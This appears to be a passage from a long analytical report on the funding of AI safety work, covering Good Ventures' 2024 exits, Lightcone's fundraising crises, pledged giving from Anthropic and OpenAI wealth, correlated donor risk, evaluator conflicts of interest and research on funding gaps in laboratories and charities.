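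Moskovitz took this as an accusation of lying, and replied that he really was reducing the number of areas he had to deal with. He said he had to exclude things in "broad strokes" because a more selective approach had failed. He also disliked what he saw as the rationality community's readiness to welcome people with fringe opinions so long as they were right about something else. He wrote that he had no control over the norms of the effective altruism community, but could control "whether I fuel it".

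Habryka answered that he hadn't meant to accuse anyone of lying, though he thought Berger's post should have been clearer about what kind of exclusion this was. He denied that the community welcomed everyone with a contrarian view. He argued that the community judged an idea separately from the other opinions of the person who held it, and was selective about whom it respected.

Habryka's description seems factually right. He later explained in Lightcone's appeal that an organisation could become ineligible if even a fraction of its work was rationality community building, even if there was a strong case for funding it on other grounds. But Moskovitz may not have had a better option, because a donor who wants to feel responsible for each grant and has no time to examine each grantee can only exclude by category. Habryka had a great deal to lose, which is a reason to read his account with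 some care, though much of it was about other people's work.

They also disagreed about whether the excluded work attracted other donors or put them off. Habryka thought that unusual ideas had attracted Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Moskovitz believed that the movement was becoming less appealing to new donors, partly because it had expanded into these areas. There is some evidence for each view. Buterin and McCaleb each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023, but Open Philanthropy still attracted large sums from other donors in 2025, after the narrowing. Neither fact shows what those donors would have done otherwise.

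Habryka also complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his attempts to bring in more funders. Lightcone had helped build the system that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to allocate grants, and had started another programme, Lightspeed Grants, which other donors could join. It asked Open Philanthropy to help with the development and running costs. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy replied after six months of delays that it would fund only LessWrong. Another forum member thought it was natural to leave such projects to Tallinn, since they mostly distributed his money. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear of the refusal and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

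#### How independent was Open Philanthropy?

The discussion also covered how far Open Philanthropy could act on its own judgement. Habryka was confident that its staff could no longer make many of the grants they considered most valuable. Berger replied that staff had always worked within limits and would now face somewhat more of them, and that they would disagree about how much of a loss this was. He confirmed that Good Ventures had not left it to Open Philanthropy to weigh the benefits and drawbacks.

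An anonymous forum member claimed that staff had heard internally that the organisation no longer did certain kinds of work, rather than that it needed another donor for them. Berger said it would still take on the excluded areas if a new donor wanted to pay. Both accounts could be true, since people in a large organisation often hear a policy second-hand.

Moskovitz, who did not have a controlling vote on Open Philanthropy's board, said he would be happy to leave it or to enlarge it so that his vote counted for less. He wrote that his apparent power came from the lack of other funders, so changing the board would not by itself have given the staff much more freedom.

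Habryka doubted that a new donor could get fully independent advice from Open Philanthropy, because it was so closely tied to Moskovitz. He thought some of its staff should leave and set up a separate organisation if a new donor arrived with a very large sum. Moskovitz preferred to be just one of several important donors to Open Philanthropy, though he said he would also be content with separate organisations.

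### How Lightcone nearly ran out of money

Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw funding from part of Lightcone's work before Good Ventures made its announcement. In 2023, it recommended two grants to Lightcone, totaling $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an exit grant for everything else Lightcone did.

In 2022, Lightcone had three main funders: the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In late 2024, Habryka estimated very roughly that two-thirds of that support was gone and another sixth was repaying Tallinn's advance, which left one-sixth. The Survival and Flourishing Fund couldn't easily make up the difference. About half of the people who recommended its grants were friends with Lightcone's staff, so they had to abstain from decisions about Lightcone.

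Lightcone had cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million. It had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to need about $3 million over the next 12 months. At that rate, and without new income, the $200,000 would have lasted less than four weeks. Lightcone also owned a building worth about $1 million, but was having trouble getting a bank to lend against it.

Lightcone's own choices caused some of this. While money was plentiful, it had bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million turning it into Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and visiting researchers. It owed $1 million a year in interest on the purchase, and it had postponed the 2024 payment to March 2025, so two payments fell within the 12 months it was raising money for. FTX hadn't paid for Lighthaven directly, but it had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. When a funder disappears,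 recipients can still be bound by commitments they made because they expected it to stay.

Lighthaven's revenue in 2024 was about $1.8 million, nearly twice what Lightcone had originally projected, though its costs were also higher than expected. LessWrong, by contrast, had almost nothing to sell. Habryka estimated that advertisements would bring in about $40,000 a year, while the site cost more than $1 million to run.

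Good results had not protected Lightcone either. In a 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy asked people doing work it valued what had helped them. LessWrong cost about $46 per point of estimated impact, compared with $88 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. These estimates are crude, and Lightcone had an obvious reason to quote them, but they came from the funder's own research. Good Ventures also said that its exits weren't a judgement on the grantees' work.

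Lightcone might have lost the money even without Good Ventures' exit. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who had worked on earlier grants to Lightcone, thought that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety. But he wrote that the exit had stopped Open Philanthropy from deciding whether to give Lightcone more funding, and that he was unsure what it would have decided.

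Lightcone's 2024 appeal raised more than $2.1 million of its $3 million target, mostly from individuals. Institutional grants in mid-2025 helped cover the postponed interest, and Lightcone did not have to borrow to pay it. The donations it received for 2025 roughly matched the $3.1 million it spent beyond what Lighthaven earned.

In December 2025 Lightcone was again less than a month from running out of money. It asked for $2 million to continue as before and warned that it would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million. In that case it would start selling Lighthaven and find a home for LessWrong's existing content. Habryka did not expect to keep running the site on a much smaller budget.

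By 7 June 2026, donors had given $1,457,155 towards the $2 million goal, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*. That was 73% of the goal and only about $57,000 more than the minimum. The true total was probably higher, because people could also give through British, German and Swiss charities or transfer money and shares directly. Lightcone stayed open, and that summer it launched a new funding platform.

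### What Good Ventures reversed

In October 2025, about 15 months after the exits, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding research on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of AI policy work by right-of-centre groups, and a few smaller areas such as research on humanity's long-term strategy. For the time being, it would judge proposals in these other areas case by case. Open Philanthropy didn't regard this as a huge change, because by then it could also take such projects to other donors.

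The announcement did not mention rationality community building, wild animals or invertebrates. Two months later, Lightcone still believed that Coefficient Giving could not recommend a grant to it.

The new money may not bring back researchers who left the study of digital minds in 2024, and people who considered entering the field have seen a funder leave and return within a year and a half. Good Ventures' original statement said it would stay out of new causes "in the near term", so the reversal didn't break a promise. But few grantees can wait a year and a half without knowing whether the funder will come back.

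Moskovitz also found a way to support projects alongside Lightcone. In mid-2026 Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, where donors choose which evaluators to follow and split the cost of projects that several of them want to fund. Moskovitz tentatively offered $5 million for the first round, rising to a total of $10 million over the first year if that round went well.

Moskovitz's contribution may have mattered more than its size suggests. Tallinn had offered $10 million on condition that other donors provided another $10 million. Without Moskovitz, the other donors' tentative pledges came to about $9.3 million, although two anonymous donors had said they might give more than the minimum listed. Participants had settled the first round's grants by mid-November, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*.

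The platform fits what Moskovitz asked for in 2024 quite well. He decides where his own money goes, cannot block anyone else's grant, and shares the work of assessing projects with other donors. Critics may still connect him with grants he didn't fund, as they did in San Francisco. His willingness to accept that risk suggests that he objected to being the only large funder as much as to the people involved.

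Lightcone can also earn money from the arrangement, because donors pay it a 3% fee. On $20 million, the middle of its original forecast for the first round, that would be $600,000 before running costs and discounts for large donors. On the $45 million it was forecasting by November, the fee would be $1.35 million, nearly as much as it had needed to survive the year. Lightcone would then depend less on appeals to its readers and more on a few large donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz, continuing to use its platform.

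### What a 5% cut can do to one recipient

Suppose that a foundation gives away $600 million a year and decides to cut 5%, or $30 million. If it reduces every grant by 5%, most recipients will cope. If it leaves a few sub-causes instead, it might drop 20 organisations that each spend $2 million a year and rely on it for 75% of their income:

20 × $2 million × 0.75 = $30 million

Each of the 20 loses three-quarters of its income, although the foundation still gives 95% as much as before and can truthfully call the change small.

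The part of Lightcone's 2023 grants that supported LessWrong and new projects averaged about $1.3 million a year. That would be about 0.2% of the imaginary foundation's giving, but it was 43% of the $3 million that Lightcone needed for the following year. A 10% limit on cuts to any focus area doesn't protect an organisation whose entire grant could be cut without exceeding that limit.

Lightcone's survival doesn't show that recipients of this kind usually recover. LessWrong had around three million users a year, some of them well paid and convinced that the site had changed their careers. Several prominent writers publicly urged people to donate. A small group that studies insect welfare, or a researcher with a one-year grant, can't raise $2 million from readers. Lightcone was also unusual in owning property it could have sold.

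Lightcone also did not return to its earlier size. It postponed plans for a research institute to succeed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed in 2024, and did less to improve how donors find projects. It began two fundraising appeals in a row with less than a month's money in the bank. If a few large donors had decided not to give in either year, Lightcone might have closed after its earlier funders left.

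As in nuclear security, the evidence mostly leaves out recipients that closed. It also leaves out most people who never entered alignment research because a promised FTX grant fell through. Outsiders can't calculate what share of grantees survived the 2024 exits, because Good Ventures never published the names of those it dropped.

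## Does money from AI companies reduce the dependence?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. At the offer price of $83 a share, the pledged equity is worth $112 billion, about 200 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025. A small part of it could end the field's reliance on Good Ventures. But little of the new money has reached any charity, almost none of the donors have said how much will go to AI safety, and their fortunes all depend on the same few companies.

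### What donors have promised and what they have paid

The founders' pledge is the least binding of the promises. According to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledge a set of "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. The founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering. But each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, so together they have nearly $2 billion before tax that they could give now. The US Treasury Secretary said that one founder would soon make a large donation to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children, so the first gift to attract attention will not go to science.

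The pledge's value has also changed quickly. Sataua (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that it was worth nearly $80 billion in October at the latest private share price. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, which would make the pledge worth about $160 billion, although the founders had not promised a larger fraction since October.

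Anthropic has thousands of employees, so their donations may matter more to small organisations. When they donate equity, the company adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving staff and one for each given by newer staff. About half of the 5,300 employees take part. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, participants had pledged $23 billion and would draw $53 billion in matches. The average pledge is nearly $9 million per participant, though a few very large pledges surely raise that figure. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

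Even then, a donated share may not fund research immediately. Many employees are likely to use a donor-advised fund, an account that gives donors an immediate tax deduction and lets them choose charities later. Fortune (2026) reports that these accounts pay out only around a quarter of their assets in a year. In a July 2026 debate, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Rob Reich called them a scandal because they have no minimum payout and the firms that run them earn fees on whatever stays invested. Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger was less worried because he believed the average payout was about 20%, well above the 5% typical of private foundations. Reich replied that nobody publishes figures for individual accounts. An average of 20% could mean that every account pays out a fifth of its assets, or that some pay out much more while others pay out nothing.

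Anthropic also plans a Public Benefit Fund, to which it committed 5% of its shares in October, subject to stockholders' approval (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. After one such rise, the fund could hold 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, so its stake would be worth more than double the original 5% (0.07 × 1.5 = 0.105, compared with 0.05).

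The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which therefore keeps control of the money. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic says that research relevant to AI safety also has commercial value, so it belongs inside Anthropic itself. Anthropic doesn't rule out grants to outside alignment researchers, but those researchers would be unwise to budget for any.

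The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, already owns 26% of the company. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values this stake at about $130 billion, which implies that all of OpenAI is worth $500 billion. In May, Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, used a valuation of $850 billion, which makes the stake worth about $220 billion. Olson's figure is probably based on an older valuation.

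The OpenAI Foundation has promised $1 billion in grants for 2026 and $25 billion in the long run. In the year before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, it gave away $7.5 million, according to Mentat's *A $130B nonprofit that gave away $7.5M*. It has no legal minimum for its giving because it is still a public charity. Berger expects it to become a private foundation eventually. It would then have to spend between $6.5 billion and $11 billion a year, at a 5% payout.

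| Source | Headline value | Can it be spent now? | Known to be paid | Known to be for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders | $112 billion at $83 a share | Mostly not for up to a year | No total published | No amount set |
| Anthropic employees, with matches | $76 billion at $95 a share | Mostly not until spring 2027 | None of this sum by 21 November | No amount set |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion at $83 a share | Needs stockholders' approval | None by 21 November | No amount set |
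| OpenAI Foundation | $130–220 billion | In part; $1 billion promised for 2026 | No total published | Over $130 million planned for "AI resilience", which also covers other risks |

The entries for employees and the fund are based on *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal points out that donors had not yet given any of the $156 billion. Anthropic has separately committed $400 million to three programmes, none of them for alignment research: $200 million to study AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to place early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco.

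### Where the figure of $37 billion a year comes from

The most widely quoted forecast of this giving is a short calculation by Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*. It starts with three pools of assets at May 2026 valuations:

- the OpenAI Foundation: 26% of $850 billion, or about $220 billion
- Anthropic's founders: 80% of the 13% of the company that Ransohoff assumed they owned, at a valuation of $900 billion, or about $90 billion
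- Anthropic's employees: about $60 billion, scaled up cautiously from an estimate made when the company was worth $350 billion

Together they come to $370 billion. Ransohoff assumed the donors would want to spend 10% of that each year, which gives $37 billion a year. Foundations pay out 5–9% on average and donor-advised funds 20–25%, so 10% isn't obviously too high. Ransohoff called this "napkin math" and said the result is what donors would intend to spend if they found enough worth funding.

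The share offering provides a check on Ransohoff's figure of 13% for the founders' stake in Anthropic. If 80% of the founders' equity was worth $112 billion at the offer price, all of it was worth $140 billion, or about 9% of a company valued at $1.5 trillion. The 13% was too high, but the rise in Anthropic's value more than made up for it. With $112 billion for the founders, about $66 billion for employees and matches at the same share price, and the same $220 billion for OpenAI, the total is $398 billion, or about $40 billion a year. Adding the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced five months after the essay, would raise the yearly figure to about $47 billion.

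The result is a product, so it moves in proportion to share prices and to the payout rate:

| Assets | Yearly payout | Yearly giving |
|---|---|---|
| $370 billion | 10% | $37 billion |
| $740 billion (both companies double) | 15% | $111 billion |
| $185 billion (both companies halve) | 10% | $18.5 billion |
| $370 billion | 5% | $18.5 billion |
| $370 billion | 1.5% | $5.6 billion |

The second row is Ransohoff's optimistic case, which the essay rounds down to about $100 billion. The last row uses a rate from Reich, who said that in earlier booms even the wealthy tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. His comparison is a little unfair to Ransohoff, because people who have already pledged most of their equity, or put it in a charitable account, have committed more than the average rich person. But the pledge has no deadline, so a founder could keep it while giving very little this decade.

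Reich also said that the forecast could be too low, because people who believe that AI will transform the world within ten or twenty years have a strong motive to spend before it does. Berger found 10% plausible for a similar reason but said that the range of possible outcomes was much wider than a single figure suggests, because they depend on the valuations of "two specific and potentially volatile companies".

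Nobody knows what share would go to AI safety. One percent of $37 billion is $370 million, nearly two-thirds of what the field received from all philanthropic donors in 2025. Berger expects historically large increases in AI safety giving. So I think the new money will probably make the field much richer, even if the forecast is several times too high. More money would not necessarily make the field's income steadier.

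### How often two funders cut at once

Suppose a field has two funders, each with a 10% chance of making a large cut in any year. The chance that both cut in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% if their decisions are independent, and higher if they are correlated.

To see how much higher, let X equal 1 in a year when the first funder cuts and 0 otherwise, and let Y do the same for the second. If the chances of a cut are p₁ and p₂, the standard deviations of X and Y are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Their covariance is the chance that both cut, minus p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and rearranging that definition gives

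P(both cut) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

With both chances at 10% and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to

0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055

So both funders cut in 5.5% of years, or about once in 18 years instead of once in 100. The chance that at least one funder cuts in a given year falls from 19% to 14.5%, because more of the cuts happen together. But in years with a cut, the chance that both funders cut rises from 5% to 38%.

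Nobody has measured the real correlation for these donors, but modest assumptions can produce one of about 0.5. Suppose that AI shares crash in one year out of 20 and that both funders always cut in those years. In other years, each has a 5.3% chance of cutting for its own reasons, which keeps its overall chance at 10%. Both then cut in 5.3% of all years, and the correlation is 0.47.

Adding donors of the same kind helps less and less. If n equal donors each have the same chance of a cut and every pair has correlation ρ, the field's income varies as much as it would with

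n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent donors. Ten donors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. However many more arrive, the number never reaches 2. In the crash example, a thousand donors would still all cut together in at least one year out of 20.

### Which donors hold the same shares

Anthropic's founders, its employees and its Public Benefit Fund all hold Anthropic stock, so a fall in its price reduces what all of them can give. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) makes the same point about all of the company's giving. The OpenAI Foundation holds a different company's shares, but bad news for one AI company is often bad news for the others. On its second day of trading, Anthropic's stock fell 13% during a wider sell-off of AI shares. When FTX collapsed, grantees lost funding because their donors' wealth came from one company. That collapse involved fraud, but Anthropic's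 shares could lose most of their value without any.

Some of the field's existing donors have also invested in Anthropic. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz were early investors. A spokesperson told The New York Times that they moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. The nonprofit has not been named publicly. The size of the stake matters a great deal, but Pollard gives no figure. If it is small beside their other wealth, donations from Anthropic's employees would diversify the field's income considerably. If it is large, and the nonprofit pays for AI safety work, the new donors would partly add to the main funder's existing bet on Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

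Coefficient Giving's plans also depend on the new wealth, regardless of which shares its own donors hold. When it raised its commitment to GiveWell in July, it said it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Berger said that month that the organization might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to the expected money. Spending faster makes sense if other donors will arrive soon, because a grant achieves more while money is scarce. But if AI shares collapsed and those donors stayed away, Coefficient Giving would have a reason to cut back at the same time.

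TNW argued that a fall in AI valuations would shrink the budget for auditing AI companies just when the case for auditing them grew stronger. Whether the case would grow stronger depends on why valuations fell. If a serious accident destroyed confidence in AI, the field would need more money and have less. If AI had stopped improving, some of the work would be less urgent, so the donors' losses would do relatively little harm. If AI improved faster than expected, the companies' value would probably rise and bring more money when alignment research was most pressing. A donor who worries mainly about rapid progress could therefore have good reasons to hold AI shares, but a training programme would still have to pay salaries every month, even when those shares had fallen.

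The formula uses the correlation between cuts, which may differ from the correlation between share prices. Once the restrictions on sales end, donors can sell their shares and invest in something else. An employee who sold everything in spring 2027 and put the money in an index fund would be a much more independent donor than a colleague who kept the shares. Charitable accounts can also diversify this way, but nobody yet knows how many donors will do so.

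### Who chooses the grants

Donors with unrelated fortunes could still all stop funding a project if they took advice from the same people. Pirate Wires expects the new AI millionaires to turn to a small group of organisations with roots in effective altruism, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview. But Berger told the July audience that he expected some deference to existing organisations like his, but "well under 50 percent". About half of the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which will make its own decisions, and he said Anthropic's donors were individuals whose choices he couldn't predict.

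Reich, although a critic of large philanthropy, thought new donors had good reasons to use an adviser. In his experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want to be effective, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. Giving through an organisation like Coefficient Giving can achieve all three. According to Stanford PACS, Tuna describes Coefficient Giving as "explicitly multidonor" and says more donors are joining all the time.

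An example shows how much the advice could matter. Manifund forecasts about $1.85 billion for AI safety in 2026, with an effective number of funders of 3.0. Suppose ten Anthropic donors together add another $1.85 billion, in equal parts.

| How the ten new donors are counted | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|
| Ten separate donors | 9.3 |
| One source of wealth, because all hold Anthropic shares | 3.0 |
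| One decision-maker with Coefficient Giving, because all follow its advice | 1.7 |

The field has twice as much money in every row. Yet if the ten donors all relied on Coefficient Giving's judgement, a project it disliked could seek funding from a smaller share of the field's money than it can today. The actual outcome will lie between these extremes, and if Berger's estimate of deference is right, it should be well above the bottom row. Data on how employees have directed the donations they have already made would help a great deal, but neither they nor Anthropic have to publish it.

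Some new donors may want to support causes that Good Ventures dropped. Forum members listed wild animals among the sub-causes it exited in 2024. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that funds research on wild animal welfare, told Pollard that he had been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees. He expects medium-sized donors to play an outsize role in animal advocacy. A few donors with different tastes can keep a field like wild animal welfare going even if they give a tiny share of the total, and the same could happen for parts of alignment research that Coefficient Giving won't fund.

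### Who pays the people who check AI companies

Some alignment organisations test AI companies' models, grade their safety practices or investigate their accidents. A donor whose wealth depends on one of those companies has a financial interest in what these organisations find. This would be a problem even if the donor's money were steady.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes the critics' case at the greatest length. Its example is SaferAI, which scores twelve AI companies on 65 criteria and consistently ranks Anthropic first. Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder and was an early investor in Anthropic. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on its rating method. SaferAI has no published policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. The article also points to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined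 Anthropic in January 2025.

There is little evidence that these ties have changed anyone's conclusions. SaferAI has repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, and the article found no sign that Karnofsky had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants since joining Anthropic. The article argues that the arrangement needs safeguards whatever the results, as when a drug company pays the institute that tests its drugs. In medicine, those safeguards include compulsory disclosure, independent review boards and competing sources of money, but no regulator requires anything similar here.

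Funders could also shape the field without ever asking an evaluator to change a report. If organisations whose work suits AI companies find money a little more easily, they will grow faster than the others, and after some years researchers will ask fewer questions that are awkward for the companies. This could happen even if every current grantee is honest. The article doesn't measure the effect, and doing so would be hard because nobody can count the projects that never started.

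A funder's stake in one AI company could also bias researchers against a rival company. Redwood Research and METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Redwood's main known supporter, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Tuna and Moskovitz, a couple who had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's chief competitor. They moved that stake to a nonprofit, so they don't gain personally if OpenAI looks bad, but the nonprofit would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well. Nothing suggests that this affected the investigation, but OpenAI could reasonably have raised it if the findings had been in dispute.

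Grants from the OpenAI Foundation to people who evaluate OpenAI would create the most direct conflict of interest. The foundation owns 26% of the company and appoints its board, and Manifund expects it to be the second-largest funder of AI safety in 2026. Taking equal amounts from donors tied to OpenAI and Anthropic would reduce an evaluator's incentive to favour either company. But both sets of donors could still lose money if the evaluator recommended strict rules for the whole industry.

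Berger defends philanthropic funding by arguing that the alternatives are worse. He told Smith that philanthropy can act faster than governments, and that "you don't necessarily want" the companies "regulating themselves". He said that an organisation like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without donors, and that government safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff. He also rejected the idea that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation" and said it didn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between the two companies.

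He is probably right that outside scrutiny paid for by an imperfect funder is better than no outside scrutiny. The critics could agree and still object, because their concern is where the donors' wealth comes from and who discloses it. His answer is stronger for money from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune than it would be for money from Anthropic's staff. Coefficient Giving will have to give a fuller answer as the money from Anthropic's staff grows.

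METR's search for donors outside the usual AI safety network gives it more freedom to publish unwelcome findings. But it still needs OpenAI and Anthropic to let it test models before release, and according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, METR has acknowledged that no law requires them to. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could refuse the next test, no matter how many foundations funded METR.

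## Is an organisation safer with several funders than with one?

Research on laboratories and charities only partly supports the advice charity managers commonly give one another, to find as many sources of income as they can. A second source helps an organisation survive a gap in the first, but staff have to spend time winning it, and it may slow the organisation's growth.

### What extra funders change

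Suppose a project costs $1 million a year and each of its funders has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. With one funder, the average loss is $100,000 a year. With four equal funders, it is still $100,000, because the project now has four separate 10% chances of losing $250,000. Extra funders leave the average loss unchanged, but make it arrive in smaller and more frequent pieces:

| Chance in any year of losing | One funder | Four equal funders |
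|---|---|---|
| Some income | 10% | 34% |
| At least half | 10% | 5% |
| At least three-quarters | 10% | 0.4% |

The project with four funders faces a cut about one year in three. But with $350,000 saved, it can last almost 17 months after losing one of them, while a project with the same savings and only one funder can last about four months after losing that funder. The table's figures are for funders who decide independently. Donors who hold the same AI shares or follow the same adviser would offer less protection.

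Having several funders also gives an unpopular idea more than one chance of support. When Good Ventures stopped funding research on digital minds in 2024, a second large donor with different views could have kept some of those researchers at work until Good Ventures returned. Different funders suit different stages of a project. A team that spends months examining a $100 million grant can't easily give a new group $100,000 within a week. A small fund can make that grant quickly, but it can't pay for the group's later growth.

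An organisation with one funder may start to judge its plans by what that funder would think of them. Mark Hager and ChiaKo Hung, who study nonprofits, wrote in Nonprofit Quarterly that varied income can free an organisation from answering to a single funder, though they left open whether answering to many is better.

Donors benefit too. Moskovitz complained of being blamed for what his grantees did with other people's money. Critics would find it harder to hold him responsible for an organisation if he paid only a fifth of its costs, and he might feel less need to exclude whole categories of work.

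One way to judge an organisation's exposure is to ask whether another funder could take the place of its largest supporter. This looks difficult for Redwood Research, because Coefficient Giving's newer commitment to it is worth, in a single year, at least 58% of what Longview, the next-largest funder, gave to the whole field in 2025.

### What extra funders cost

Every funder requires an application, and most require reports. Suppose an application takes two weeks of staff time and one in three succeeds. To raise $500,000 from a single grant, an organisation will write three applications on average, which takes six weeks. To raise the same amount from five grants of $100,000, it will write 15, which takes 30 weeks, or more than half of one employee's working year.

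New types of income also need new skills. Hager and Hung point out that an organisation that is good at asking individuals for donations may not know how to manage a government contract or run a café. A contract may also pay less than the work costs, so the organisation has to cover the difference from other income. Income from one source can also reduce income from another. In their example, a visitor buys a book in a museum shop, which earns the museum $15, and then ignores an appeal for $150 because he feels he has already done his part.

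Lightcone's conference campus earned money after the organisation had lost most of its grants, but buying it had also left Lightcone with a large interest bill.

Unlike most small funders, a large one can employ specialists who understand the work and know what other groups are doing. A donor who makes three grants a year has to rely on reputation. A large funder can also commit for longer. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) cites research on the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's programme for individual scientists, which gives them more freedom and effectively longer grants than the government does. Those scientists were more likely to produce high-impact papers and to explore new directions. But the same institute stopped its inclusive teaching awards halfway through, so a long commitment from one funder protects a grantee only while the funder chooses to honour it.

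### Laboratories with one grant and with several

The clearest evidence that a second source helps comes from American biomedical laboratories. Many depend on the R01, a grant that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards for four or five years and may then renew. Sometimes the NIH approves a renewal but pays late, for instance because Congress hasn't passed a budget.

Tham used payment records from 31 universities to compare laboratories whose renewed grants started more than 30 days late with laboratories that had no such gap. He tracked their monthly spending for about a year before and after the old grant expired. The agency eventually renewed every grant in the study, so the comparison measures the effect of a temporary gap and excludes laboratories that lost their grant for good.

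| | Laboratories with one grant | Laboratories with several |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals studied | 356 | 693 |
| Renewals that came late | 72 | 165 |
| Effect of a gap on spending | 96% lower in the worst month | Roughly stable |
| Effect on number of staff paid, month after expiry | 87% fewer | 22% fewer |

Laboratories whose only grant lapsed spent 52% less than similar laboratories without a funding gap over the 16 months starting three months before the expiry date. Their spending took about nine months after expiry to catch up. A year after expiry, their postdoctoral researchers were still 13 percentage points less likely to be on any grant's payroll.

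Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, linked laboratory staff to American tax and census records. After a gap in funding, staff of single-grant laboratories were 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, a rise of about 40%. Around half of these additional people had apparently moved abroad, and most of them published less. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than staff whose laboratories had no gap. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were affected most, while professors kept their jobs. The researchers found no effect on employment or earnings in laboratories with several grants.

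Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. Tham and colleagues take this to mean that universities can't cover even a brief shortfall. Researchers also don't know at the time that a gap will be brief. One scientist told them that a technician had already moved to another job by the time the money came.

Tham found no clear effect on publications, even in a larger sample of about 22,000 renewals. The laboratories may have used the gap to write up finished experiments, or their universities may have lent them money. Papers also appear so long after the work that a few lost months might not show up in yearly counts. A funder that judged a field by its papers might therefore think a gap had done no harm, even though trained staff had left.

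The study has two limits that matter for other organisations. Laboratories with several grants were larger, with a median of eight employees instead of four, and their size or their leaders' seniority may have provided some of the protection. More importantly, Tham counted only NIH grants, so a laboratory with several grants may have had just one funder. Its protection came from a second grant that didn't expire at the same time.

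That helps when a payment is late, but much less when the funder changes course. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze nearly all federal research money at Harvard, including a $7 million NIH grant to the cancer biologist Joan Brugge. Brugge lost seven of her 18 laboratory staff, according to KFF Health News' *NIH Grant Disruptions Slow Down Breast Cancer Research*. The government restored the money in September, but had meanwhile told Harvard researchers not to bother applying for the next round of grants. A judge overturned that instruction too late for Brugge to meet the deadline. A second NIH grant would probably have been frozen along with the first, whereas money from a foundation would not have been.

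These studies are good evidence that a small research nonprofit with one donor would lose staff during a gap in its only grant, and that a second grant with a different end date would keep many of them. The damage could well be worse than at a university, which can give graduate students some teaching and keeps paying its professors. But a nonprofit can often build up savings, which a laboratory on a federal grant seldom can.

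### Do charities with varied income last longer?

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, reached different answers in 2019. Hung and Lu (2023), who each worked on one of them, summarise both in *Meta-Analysis for Nonprofit Research*. Hung and Hager combined 296 estimates from 40 studies and found that charities with more varied income had slightly better financial health. Lu, Lin and Wang combined 258 estimates from 23 studies and found no link between varied income and financial vulnerability. They also found that charities with more varied income had slightly lower financial capacity, roughly the resources a charity has to work with.

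These results conflict less than they seem to. "Financial health" can mean growth, steady income, large assets or survival, and Hung and Hager combined several of these. If varied income makes a charity steadier but slows its growth, the average will depend on which outcomes the earlier researchers studied. Hung and Hager's result also changed with the country, the period and the way of measuring variety. An average effect this small and changeable is of little use to a manager deciding whether to open a shop or approach another foundation. In an article for managers, Hager and Hung judged the arguments for and against varied income to be about even.

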